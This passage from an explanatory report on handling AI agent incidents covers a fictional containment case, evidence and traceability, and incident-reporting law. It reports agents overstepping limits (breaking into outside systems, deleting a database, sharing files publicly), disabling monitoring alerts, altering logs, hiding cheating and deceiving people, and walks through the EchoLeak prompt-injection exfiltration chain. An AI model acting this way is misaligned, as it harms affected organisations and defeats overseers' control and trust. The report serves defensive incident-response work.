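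Practices 8 to 10, which deal with affected parties, government and the public, come last in the document but apply throughout an incident. Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. Beyond any reports the law requires, the agencies ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as identify the system it compromised. Operators should make public disclosures as early as feasible, where appropriate.

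### Do the practices neglect the people agents reach?

Parnes objects that the practices serve the laboratories running agents and leave out the organisations those agents reach. By his count, about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also points out that the recommended monitoring does not cover the logins, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

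Parnes works for Mitiga, a security vendor that could benefit if more companies bought that kind of monitoring. But his facts about who was affected don't depend on his employer, and an organisation that has never used an agent could reasonably ask what to do when someone else's agent breaks in.

The document's scope answers much of this. Its title limits it to training and evaluation, and its stated audience is the organisations doing that work. For an organisation that an agent breaks into, the event is a cybersecurity incident, which SP 800-61 already covers. The agencies note in a footnote that a control incident at one organisation can cause a cybersecurity incident at another. Parnes himself tells affected organisations to treat the event as an intrusion and report it.

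The practices also do more for outsiders than Parnes's headline suggests, by asking laboratories to notify them, accept their reports and send them evidence. Parnes criticises the advice that a laboratory should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", because it leaves affected organisations to revoke their own. That limit is reasonable, since a laboratory usually has no authority to change accounts in another organisation's systems, and should not have it.

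His objection is stronger when applied to deployers. The agencies say the practices may apply to them, but a company that rents an agent can't preserve the model's weights or rebuild the model from a verified copy. It mostly controls the agent's logins and permissions. The practices cover these under prevention and credential revocation, but a deployer that followed only the list of monitoring layers could miss the most useful records it has.

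NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would be more useful to a company whose agent emails the wrong client, because that incident doesn't involve an attack.

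Organisations that don't run agents can prepare too. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests checking whether an incident plan covers cases where a vendor's internal test breaks into the organisation's systems. The plan should list whom to call, what to request from the vendor and what the organisation owes its customers. It should also name a contact that a laboratory can easily find, since OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach went to a general address.

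### What deployers can use now

The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its framework for a wider audience, including security leaders, engineers, incident responders and compliance staff. It gives companies options short of turning an agent off, such as disabling one tool, slowing requests or requiring human approval. For example, a company could stop an agent from sending email but let it keep sorting files, provided the fault clearly lies in how it uses email.

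The framework also assigns responsibility for decisions. In its sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, lawyers advise and the communications team is informed. This could be too slow if the engineer has to wait for legal advice at two in the morning. A company can avoid the delay by having its lawyers agree in advance when the engineer may act alone.

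The framework's six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as prompt injection, poisoned training data and false information planted in an agent's memory. The coalition lists unexpected or harmful outputs as a type of incident but provides no sample playbook for an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. The October practices, by contrast, exclude prompt injection from their definition of a control incident. A deployer should therefore use both, particularly since it may not know on the first day which kind of incident it has.

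Neither can give a company access to records that only its vendor holds. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop recommended contract terms on incident notices, audit rights and access to evidence. A company has much more bargaining power over these terms before it signs than during an incident.

Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that companies prepare for each AI system by listing the accounts and keys the system uses, mapping where its data goes, describing how it tends to fail, and drawing up a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the company can isolate without stopping essential work, and the consequences of doing nothing.

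### A worked case

A fictional software company uses a vendor-hosted agent with access to its email, code and cloud storage. At 9:00 on a Monday, an employee asks the agent to repair a nightly backup that has been failing since Friday. At 11:30, a customer phones to ask why the company has sent it another customer's files.

The agent has taken several actions that nobody requested. It has made a storage folder available to anyone with the link and emailed the link to two customers, asking them to check the files. It has also created a new access key and added a job to the code repository that will use the key every night.

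| Step | What the company does | What can go wrong in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the run | Pauses the agent and other runs with the same setup | If it revokes credentials first, the agent may look for another way in |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Disables the agent's account and new key, ends its sessions and closes the public link | If it investigates first, strangers can keep opening the folder |
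| 3. Preserve records | Copies the agent's log and the audit logs of all three services | If it restores first, it may overwrite evidence of what changed |
| 4. Find other runs | Looks for uses of the new key and for similar actions by other runs | If it restores first, another run may repeat the damage |
| 5. Notify third parties | Contacts both recipients, the files' owner and the agent's vendor | If it waits until everything works again, recipients may have shared the files |
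| 6. Restore | Removes the nightly job and repairs files from a clean copy | If the key still works, the job may change the files again that night |
| 7. Test before restart | Checks that new controls block the recorded actions | If it restarts first, it tests the repair on real customers |

The company should pause the run if the product allows it, because ending the run may delete the temporary machine the agent was working on. The October practices recommend single-use machines as a safeguard, so well-run systems may lose evidence this way unless someone saves a copy. If the agent has no stop control, the company has to begin with the agent's credentials and should then cut off all three services together, because an agent that has lost only its storage access can still send email.

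The company should disable the agent's account and end its open sessions before replacing any secrets the agent could have read. If it changes a stored password while the account still works, another run can read the new password. It should disable the account and the new key rather than delete them, because deletion can remove settings that investigators need.

The vendor can't do all of this. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes how attackers compromised a ConnectWise cloud backup product in 2026. ConnectWise disabled its own connections but couldn't determine what had happened in every customer's Microsoft 365 account, so customers had to investigate for themselves. In the fictional case, the access key would still work even if the vendor shut the agent down completely.

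If it has enough staff, the company can carry out several steps at once, with one person copying logs while another revokes access. Copying shouldn't delay revocation, because anyone with the link could open the folder in the next minute, and most audit logs will still exist in an hour.

The search for other runs should include anything this run left behind, because later agents may use it, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Here, another run could find the access key in the repository and use it for an unrelated task, as if an employee had put it there.

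The company can send the first notice as soon as it has closed the link. The notice should tell the two recipients which files they received and ask them to delete any copies. The company also needs to tell the customer who owns the files, even though the agent never contacted that customer. It should notify the vendor too, because the vendor may hold the only full record of the agent's actions and its other customers may have the same fault.

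Restoring the most recent backup would be a mistake if it ran after 9:00, because it could bring back the nightly job. The last good backup dates from Thursday night, so restoring that one would lose Friday's work unless the company can recover the work from the repository's history. Restoring a backup also can't undo the disclosure of the files.

Before restarting, the company can replay the agent's recorded actions against its new controls and check that they block the public link, the emails and the key. This is more reliable than rerunning the task, because an agent may behave differently each time. If the agent misbehaves in 2% of such tasks and the company has fixed nothing, it would still pass all 20 of 20 independent trials about 67% of the time. The company would need roughly 150 clean trials to bring that chance below 5%.

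The company can wait until after the first hour to investigate whether a hidden instruction in an email caused the incident, because the answer wouldn't change how it contains the agent. But it needs to investigate before restarting the agent. If the instruction is still in the mailbox or saved in the agent's memory, the agent could read it and do the same thing again. If the cause remains unclear, the company can restart the agent without permission to email outsiders, share files publicly or create keys.

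## What evidence is needed to find out why an agent failed?

In the worked case, the fictional software company knows that its agent opened a storage folder to the public, but not why. The agent may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, misunderstood the request to repair the backup, or followed a badly written system prompt. Each cause needs a different fix. The company can tell them apart only if someone has kept the records needed for traceability. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about an agent that reads files and runs tools, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an agent produced an output or action, including its inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and tool calls.

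### Three kinds of cause

Aviation investigators trace an accident from the crew's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's practices. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents. They look for system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next; contextual factors, which depend on the task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, in which the agent handles the task badly. They divide cognitive errors into four types, illustrated below by a coding agent adding Stripe payments to a website.

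| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training, the system prompt or the harness makes failure more likely | In May 2025, a changed system prompt led xAI's Grok chatbot to raise alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
| Contextual factor | The task, a tool or outside information causes trouble | A tool's description contains a hidden instruction to send user data to an attacker |
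| Cognitive error: observation | The agent overlooks something | It misses existing code and plans a duplicate |
| Cognitive error: understanding | The agent misreads what it has seen | It does not realise that subscriptions need repeat billing |
| Cognitive error: decision | The agent chooses a poor course of action | It builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one |
| Cognitive error: execution | The agent carries out its plan badly | It leaves out error handling |

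Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that people can observe in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that agents think as humans do.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain of causes, and earlier factors usually lead to them. When an agent sends out private data because of malicious instructions on a web page, someone has planted the instructions, the harness has failed to screen them out, and the agent has followed them. Listing all three causes helps because the developer can improve the screening and the deployer can block the site.

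The categories sometimes overlap. For example, the rule that scores a model during training is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category points to a useful fix.

An agent's records will not show every cause of a failure. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need the organisation's records, such as design changes after release, documented safeguards and procedures for escalating problems. For example, the agents' logs could not show why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue before the Hugging Face break-in.

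### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues match each type of evidence to the causes it can help identify. The table condenses their 18 types into six rows.

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log: system prompt, harness logs | Yes | No | No |
| Activity log: user's prompts, outside content the agent read | No | Yes | No |
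| Activity log: reasoning text, responses, actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and internal files | Yes | No | No |
| Settings and access to the system, mainly for replaying the incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information: version, permissions, state, errors | No | Yes | No |

Investigators need the agent's activity log to tell whether a failure came from a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction. Audit logs from a company's email and storage services rarely show which it was.

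The log should cover each component separately. Many agents have filters that check what goes into the model, and some use a second model to check what comes out. If the log contains only the final answer, investigators can't tell whether a filter examined a hostile email and let it through or never received it.

Some evidence is not in the log. A browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which might not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Users may be the only people who know which accounts they connected or which software they had installed, so a vendor should ask them when they report the problem.

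Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over if investigators ask.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
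| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, change logs, harness code and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do and what access it requires | Each call and response, how the agent gained access, the tool's state before and after, errors |

The exact version reveals little about any user, so privacy is a poor reason to leave it out of the report.

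### EchoLeak: what the public record leaves open

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections does not flag it. The email also asks Copilot not to mention it.
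2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential material.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot adds an image to its answer and puts confidential details into the image's web address. Microsoft's link filter misses the address because the attacker has specified an unusual format.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It would normally block an unknown site, but the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the data to the attacker.

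The employee does not click on anything and sees, at most, a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It said it had no evidence of real attacks, so EchoLeak is better described as a vulnerability than as an incident with known victims.

EchoLeak's official entry in CVE, the public catalogue where vendors and researchers register software flaws, is much shorter than the researchers' account. The entry, CVE-2025-32711, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence as command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. It identifies the product as a service hosted by Microsoft but gives no version. CISA recorded no exploitation.

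Microsoft and NIST disagree even about the flaw's severity. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database scored it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another and could slightly affect the integrity of data, and NIST judged that neither was true.

A year later, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory on another Copilot flaw, again described the problem in one sentence. It added that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything. This is enough for an administrator deciding whether to install an update, but it doesn't explain why the assistant followed a stranger's instructions.

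Ezell and colleagues tested their framework on EchoLeak using public information. They identified a system factor (the harness caught neither the hostile input nor the harmful output) and a contextual factor (Copilot had access to an inbox containing the attacker's email), but they could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the email from its user's request, or it may have recognised the instructions as malicious and complied anyway.

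Reddy and Gujral, who drew on Aim's research, supply much of the missing detail about the filters. But outsiders can establish only which inputs got past a filter, not how Microsoft designed it. Several questions remain open, and answering each would require a different record.

| Open question | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the injection filter narrowly pass the email or miss it completely? | The filter's own log, including any score it gave |
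| Did Copilot mistake the email for its user's request? | The model's full input and reasoning text, and replays with the email changed |
| Did the repair fix the underlying weakness or only the reported attacks? | Change logs for the defences, and access to test the repaired version |
| Did anyone use the flaw before the repair? | Activity logs and the Teams service's network records for the whole period |

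The question about the repair matters because there was more than one way to exploit the flaw. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers say they gave Microsoft several attack chains. They also warn that the technique could work against other assistants that retrieve documents.

"No evidence" of real attacks is reassuring only to the extent that Microsoft had relevant logs to search. If it had kept them for 30 days, for example, a search on the day of Aim's report would have reached back only to December 2024 or January 2025. Victims could not have supplied the missing evidence, because the attack was designed so that they would not notice it.

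### Can investigators rely on the agent's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is often the quickest way to form a theory of why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. The same research found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

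Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, offer a useful way to weigh such evidence. They classify each link in a record by its origin:

- The harness may log the link directly, as when it records that a tool returned a certain file.
- A person or model may infer the link afterwards, as when an analyst concludes that the file changed the agent's plan.
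- The agent may declare the link itself, as when it writes that it relied on the file.

Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own statements the weakest evidence. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. They treat written reasoning as model output, not as an observation of the computation behind the answer.

A direct log can show that an agent read an email at 9:40 and made a folder public at 9:41, but it cannot show that the email caused the change. Even a known cause may not justify the action. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause it to delete a file without being a good reason to delete it.

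*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a paper on systems in which several agents work together, found that investigators needed to connect four things to establish causality: which agent had authority for the task, which agent actually received it and by what route, where an agent first used that authority, and what happened as a result. Neither the volume of records nor their local detail established causality, so more logging doesn't necessarily help.

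With those links in place, scores for identifying the responsible agent under one communication protocol ranged from 85.8% to 100% across the test categories. These results come from a controlled test of the paper's own system, and records of real incidents may be messier.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into text generation, so that investigators can tell which agent contributed what without relying only on inferring it afterward. This could help when an intermediate log is missing, but it would not replace records of actions such as payments or deletions.

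### Replaying an incident

Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the task with and without it. For EchoLeak, they would restore the same version of Copilot, give it the same question and documents, and run it many times each with the attacker's email and with a harmless one. They would need simulated tools, or each successful replay might send confidential data to the attacker again.

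Suppose that Copilot leaked data in 30 of 100 runs with the malicious email and in none of 100 runs without it. This would be strong evidence that the email was a cause, regardless of what Copilot wrote in its reasoning. If it leaked data in 30 runs with the email and 28 runs without it, investigators should look for another cause.

A single replay is weak evidence because a model's output is partly random. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the random seed, which helps to reproduce the same output, and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. Investigators also need the same model version and surrounding software, which the vendor may have changed since the incident.

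The log has to contain the content of each web page the agent read, not just its address, because the page may change later. An attacker can remove a hidden instruction an hour after the agent reads it, and an honest website may update its prices or terms.

Investigators also have few good ways to check whether their methods find the right cause. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covered the complete chain from evidence and tool results to memory, answers, outside effects and recovery. Some test whether a method can identify the agent or step at fault. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed others. Almost a quarter of the works it reviewed had not been peer-reviewed.

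### Could someone have changed the log?

An agent may be able to alter evidence it can reach, as one did with its public activity in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The harness should therefore write the activity log to a separate system that the agent cannot access with its credentials.

Storing the log separately protects it from the agent but not from the company that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of agent-tracing systems and found none that reported tamper-evident logs. As described, these systems write to logs that the operator could later edit, cut short or reorder. This is acceptable when engineers are debugging their own product, but it is a serious weakness when a customer and a vendor disagree about who caused a loss.

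To make changes to a log detectable, the operator can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry that also depends on the entry before it, and send the fingerprints to an outside party as the agent works. If someone later deletes or moves an entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. The outside party doesn't need to see the emails or files. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar cryptographic commitment to the log's structure, which may be enough to detect deletion and reordering without disclosing the log's contents.

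This protects only what reached the log, so it can't recover an action that the harness failed to record. The agent's explanation can also be false even if the log is unaltered.

### Will the log still exist?

Ezell and colleagues reported that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default. Both companies made exceptions where the law required storage. Vendors revise these terms and negotiate them with large customers, so a deployer should check its current contract.

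Logs kept for only 30 days would be deleted long before most incidents become public, because the median delay in Manifold's ledger is 70 days. The table compares different retention periods with that delay. A hold is an instruction to suspend deletion.

| Vendor keeps the log for | At public disclosure on day 70 | When a hold can save it |
|---|---|---|
| No time | It never existed | Never |
| 30 days | Gone for 40 days | Up to day 30 |
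| 90 days | 20 days left | Up to day 90 |
| Two years | About 22 months left | Up to two years |

The date of public disclosure matters most to customers and affected outsiders, who may not know before then that they need to ask for a hold on the logs. A vendor can place one as soon as it detects a problem. If it does so on day 12, it keeps logs that it would otherwise delete after 30 days, even if the public doesn't learn of the incident for months.

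This plan fails when an incident is detected late. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under a 30-day retention policy, the log would have been deleted 42 days before anyone looked for it.

A hold should therefore begin with the first credible complaint or alert, because the only evidence that could confirm an incident could be lost while the vendor waits for confirmation. Vendors can make holds automatic, so that a monitor's warning preserves the session before anyone reads it. This takes some extra storage, and many of the warnings will be false alarms, but the vendor can release those holds after a review.

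The request also has to identify the right log. When users report a problem to OpenAI, they can include a conversation ID, which its staff can use to find the activity log. A deployer should save such identifiers, along with the time and the account involved, and ask each connected service to preserve its records.

A deployer that chooses zero retention has to set up its own logging before an incident, and it may still be unable to capture internal reasoning or filter results that the vendor does not expose. For an agent that can move money or delete records, this is a substantial drawback to weigh against the privacy that zero retention provides.

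### The privacy objection

A full log of an agent's work can expose more sensitive information than the work itself. It may include passwords, confidential documents, private messages and everything the agent has stored about its user. It also covers people who never chose to use the agent, such as anyone who emailed its user. Keeping logs for longer leaves more data for thieves to steal or staff to misuse. Wang and colleagues warn that tracing systems could themselves become a security and compliance risk.

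Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and a detailed record of someone's emails and purchases contains many clues an attacker could use. Organisations also face legal uncertainty about storing and sharing such logs, which Ezell and colleagues say can discourage full reporting.

Redaction works better for published reports than for investigations. A vendor can remove a client's name from an email and keep the hidden instruction that caused the failure, but only if it already knows which sentence matters. If it redacts before then, it may delete evidence of the cause. Redaction can also make the log harder to verify, because an outside checker may need the missing passages. Fingerprints of the log entries, computed before redaction, would let the checker confirm that nobody had removed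 whole entries.

Tiered access is a stronger answer. The public would get a summary, the affected customer its own records, and a small group of investigators the full log under strict controls. But Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the material, and that the public would have few ways to check private findings. They propose releasing some of the incident data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies.

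They also suggest keeping logs for longer only where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. This would spare most users the longer retention, but a vendor would have to predict which uses are dangerous. A policy that covered only finance and weapons would have missed both the false police tip, which went through an ordinary web form, and EchoLeak, which could have begun with a request to summarise recent emails.

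A vendor could reduce this problem by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete the text of emails and documents after 30 days but keep times, tool calls, session identifiers and software versions for a year, after removing any personal details from the tool calls. In month three, investigators could no longer find an instruction hidden in an email or document, but they could still see which sessions sent data to an unfamiliar address, and therefore which customers to warn.

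## Which agent incidents must by law be reported, and to whom?

A vendor may have no duty under AI law to report that its agent harmed customers, even if it knows which ones. The main AI reporting laws in the EU, California and New York cover AI used for sensitive purposes or the models of the largest developers, and most of their reporting duties apply only when there is serious harm. The reports go to public authorities, which usually keep them confidential. Ordinary agent failures are more likely to fall under older laws on data breaches and cybersecurity.

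### Four duties compared

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some products | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not automatically |
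| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not automatically |

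High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services and law enforcement, along with some AI in regulated products. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. The last three duties therefore usually don't apply to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model, and Article 73 applies only if the agent has a high-risk use.

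California's reporting duty applies to frontier developers in general, as Brookings, a think tank, describes it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, instead applies it to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be Cal OES.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, according to Goodwin (2025), another law firm. New York must set up a similar channel, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Someone harmed by an agent could use these channels, but only for events that meet the narrow legal definition. IRMI adds that the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

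### What the EU calls a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

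The Act, like the OECD's definition, requires that harm has occurred, but it also requires most kinds of harm to be serious. It sets no amount at which property damage becomes serious, and it doesn't specify whether lost data counts as property. The fundamental rights category is potentially the widest, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. An agent that exposed thousands of medical files could arguably cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

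As Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the AI Act doesn't mention near misses. They are covered in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The Code doesn't generally require them to report each near miss.

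The Code also turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for a first report. They largely match Article 73's.

| Type of incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere | No separate deadline | 5 days |
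| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm covered by the definition | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for widespread infringements, which affect people in several EU countries. Under the Code, a developer must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its system's involvement, so they don't require faster detection. If a 15-day duty had covered the false tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic could have met it without acting any sooner, and its report would have gone to a regulator instead of the police.

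Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A vendor can still suspend an agent's access to prevent further damage, but if it replaces the harness, it should first save the version that failed.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. The regulation didn't change the date for Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

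The postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Before those dates, no system is legally classified as high-risk under those rules, so no provider has a high-risk system to report on. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The amending law never directly states that the duty starts on those dates, but this is the sensible practical reading.

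High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will fall under the reporting duty only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A recruitment agent first sold in 2026 might therefore remain exempt after December 2027. Agents change often, so the exemption could be short-lived, but the vendor and the regulator may disagree about whether a new model or tool is a significant change.

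The omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company, or group of companies, built both the model and the high-risk product, it generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This rule would cover a hiring agent that OpenAI built on its own model, but another vendor that built one on OpenAI's model would still report to a national authority. If one developer's model caused failures in ten vendors' products, the ten sets of reports could therefore be spread among national authorities across the EU.

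The Commission has still not finalized its guidance on what counts as a serious incident for high-risk systems, as far as public sources show. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The draft covers how to assess whether the system caused the harm and when a provider becomes aware of it, which are two of the hardest questions in an agent incident.

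### What a report has to contain

The EU has a draft reporting template for high-risk systems and a separate template for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

The Code of Practice asks developers of general-purpose models for much more information than the US laws do.

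| Information | EU Code of Practice | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end | Date of the incident |
| What happened | Chain of events, harm and those affected | Short, plain description |
| Why it must be reported | Evidence linking the model to the incident | Reasons it meets the definition |
| Model | Which model was involved | Whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model |
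| Cause | Root cause, including relevant inputs and failed safeguards | Not on the list |
| Response | What the developer has done or plans to do | Not on the list |

California's list is nearly the same as New York's. A short list makes sense for a report due in 72 hours, because the developer may not know the cause by then. But neither state's basic list requires the developer to add the cause later. A regulator would need it to tell whether two incidents came from the same fault.

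### California's fourth category

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

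The fourth category applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The category does not require anyone to have been harmed. For example, a model that falsified its logs to hide an attempt to copy its weights could meet the definition even if staff stopped it in time.

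Each condition excludes some agent incidents. The Mythos 5 agent's deception of a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's tests wouldn't qualify, because the agent deceived an outsider rather than its developer, Anthropic. The Replit agent's false statement to its user wouldn't qualify either.

The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a hacking test could still trigger the duty. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. But bypassing a network control isn't necessarily deceptive, so someone would have to show that the agents had misled OpenAI.

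OpenAI disclosed a harder case in October, in which agents weakened and turned off monitoring alerts while working on internal coding tasks. This happened outside a test of deception. Whether it was reportable depends on how the agents did it and whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that turning off an alert during routine coding put nobody at risk of mass harm. A regulator could reply that a highly capable model that will disable its monitors makes every other safeguard less reliable.

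The regulator's reading fits the purpose of a category that does not require harm, because waiting for a concrete route to a catastrophe would delay the warning. But if every disabled alert counted, the words about catastrophic risk would barely limit what must be reported. The developer first decides which reading to use, and outsiders may never learn that it faced that choice.

New York's definition may lead to similar results. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that the final version of the act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's. A developer covered by both laws will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, even if California allows 15 days for the same event.

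### Case 1: a coding agent deletes a customer's database

A small vendor sells a coding agent that runs on a large developer's model. A German furniture shop asks the agent to tidy up its test data, and the agent deletes the live database instead. The shop loses 40,000 customer records and three days of sales before it restores an old backup.

Article 73 does not apply, and still wouldn't after December 2027, because maintaining a shop's database isn't a high-risk use. Article 55 could apply only to the model's developer, and only if the loss amounted to serious harm to property or another outcome listed in the definition. Three days of lost sales at one shop probably wouldn't qualify. The developer may not hear about the failure, because the shop will complain to the vendor.

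SB 53 does not apply either. Nobody died, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the developer. Even if it had, the vendor would have no duty to report the deception because it isn't a frontier developer.

But the shop may have to report the loss under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which counts accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach, as well as theft. The shop must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A furniture shop that quickly restores every record might reasonably decide that this exception applies, but a clinic that loses medical records is much less likely to be able to rely on it. If the vendor was processing the records on the shop's behalf, the vendor must tell the shop about the breach without undue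 delay.

If the database had contained only furniture measurements, none of these laws would have required a report, and the shop would have had to rely on its contract with the vendor.

### Case 2: an agent in testing enters another firm's system

A frontier developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills. The agent leaves the test environment, finds a working password online and logs in to a Dutch logistics firm's server. It looks at a list of files, changes nothing and logs out. The developer discovers this five weeks later.

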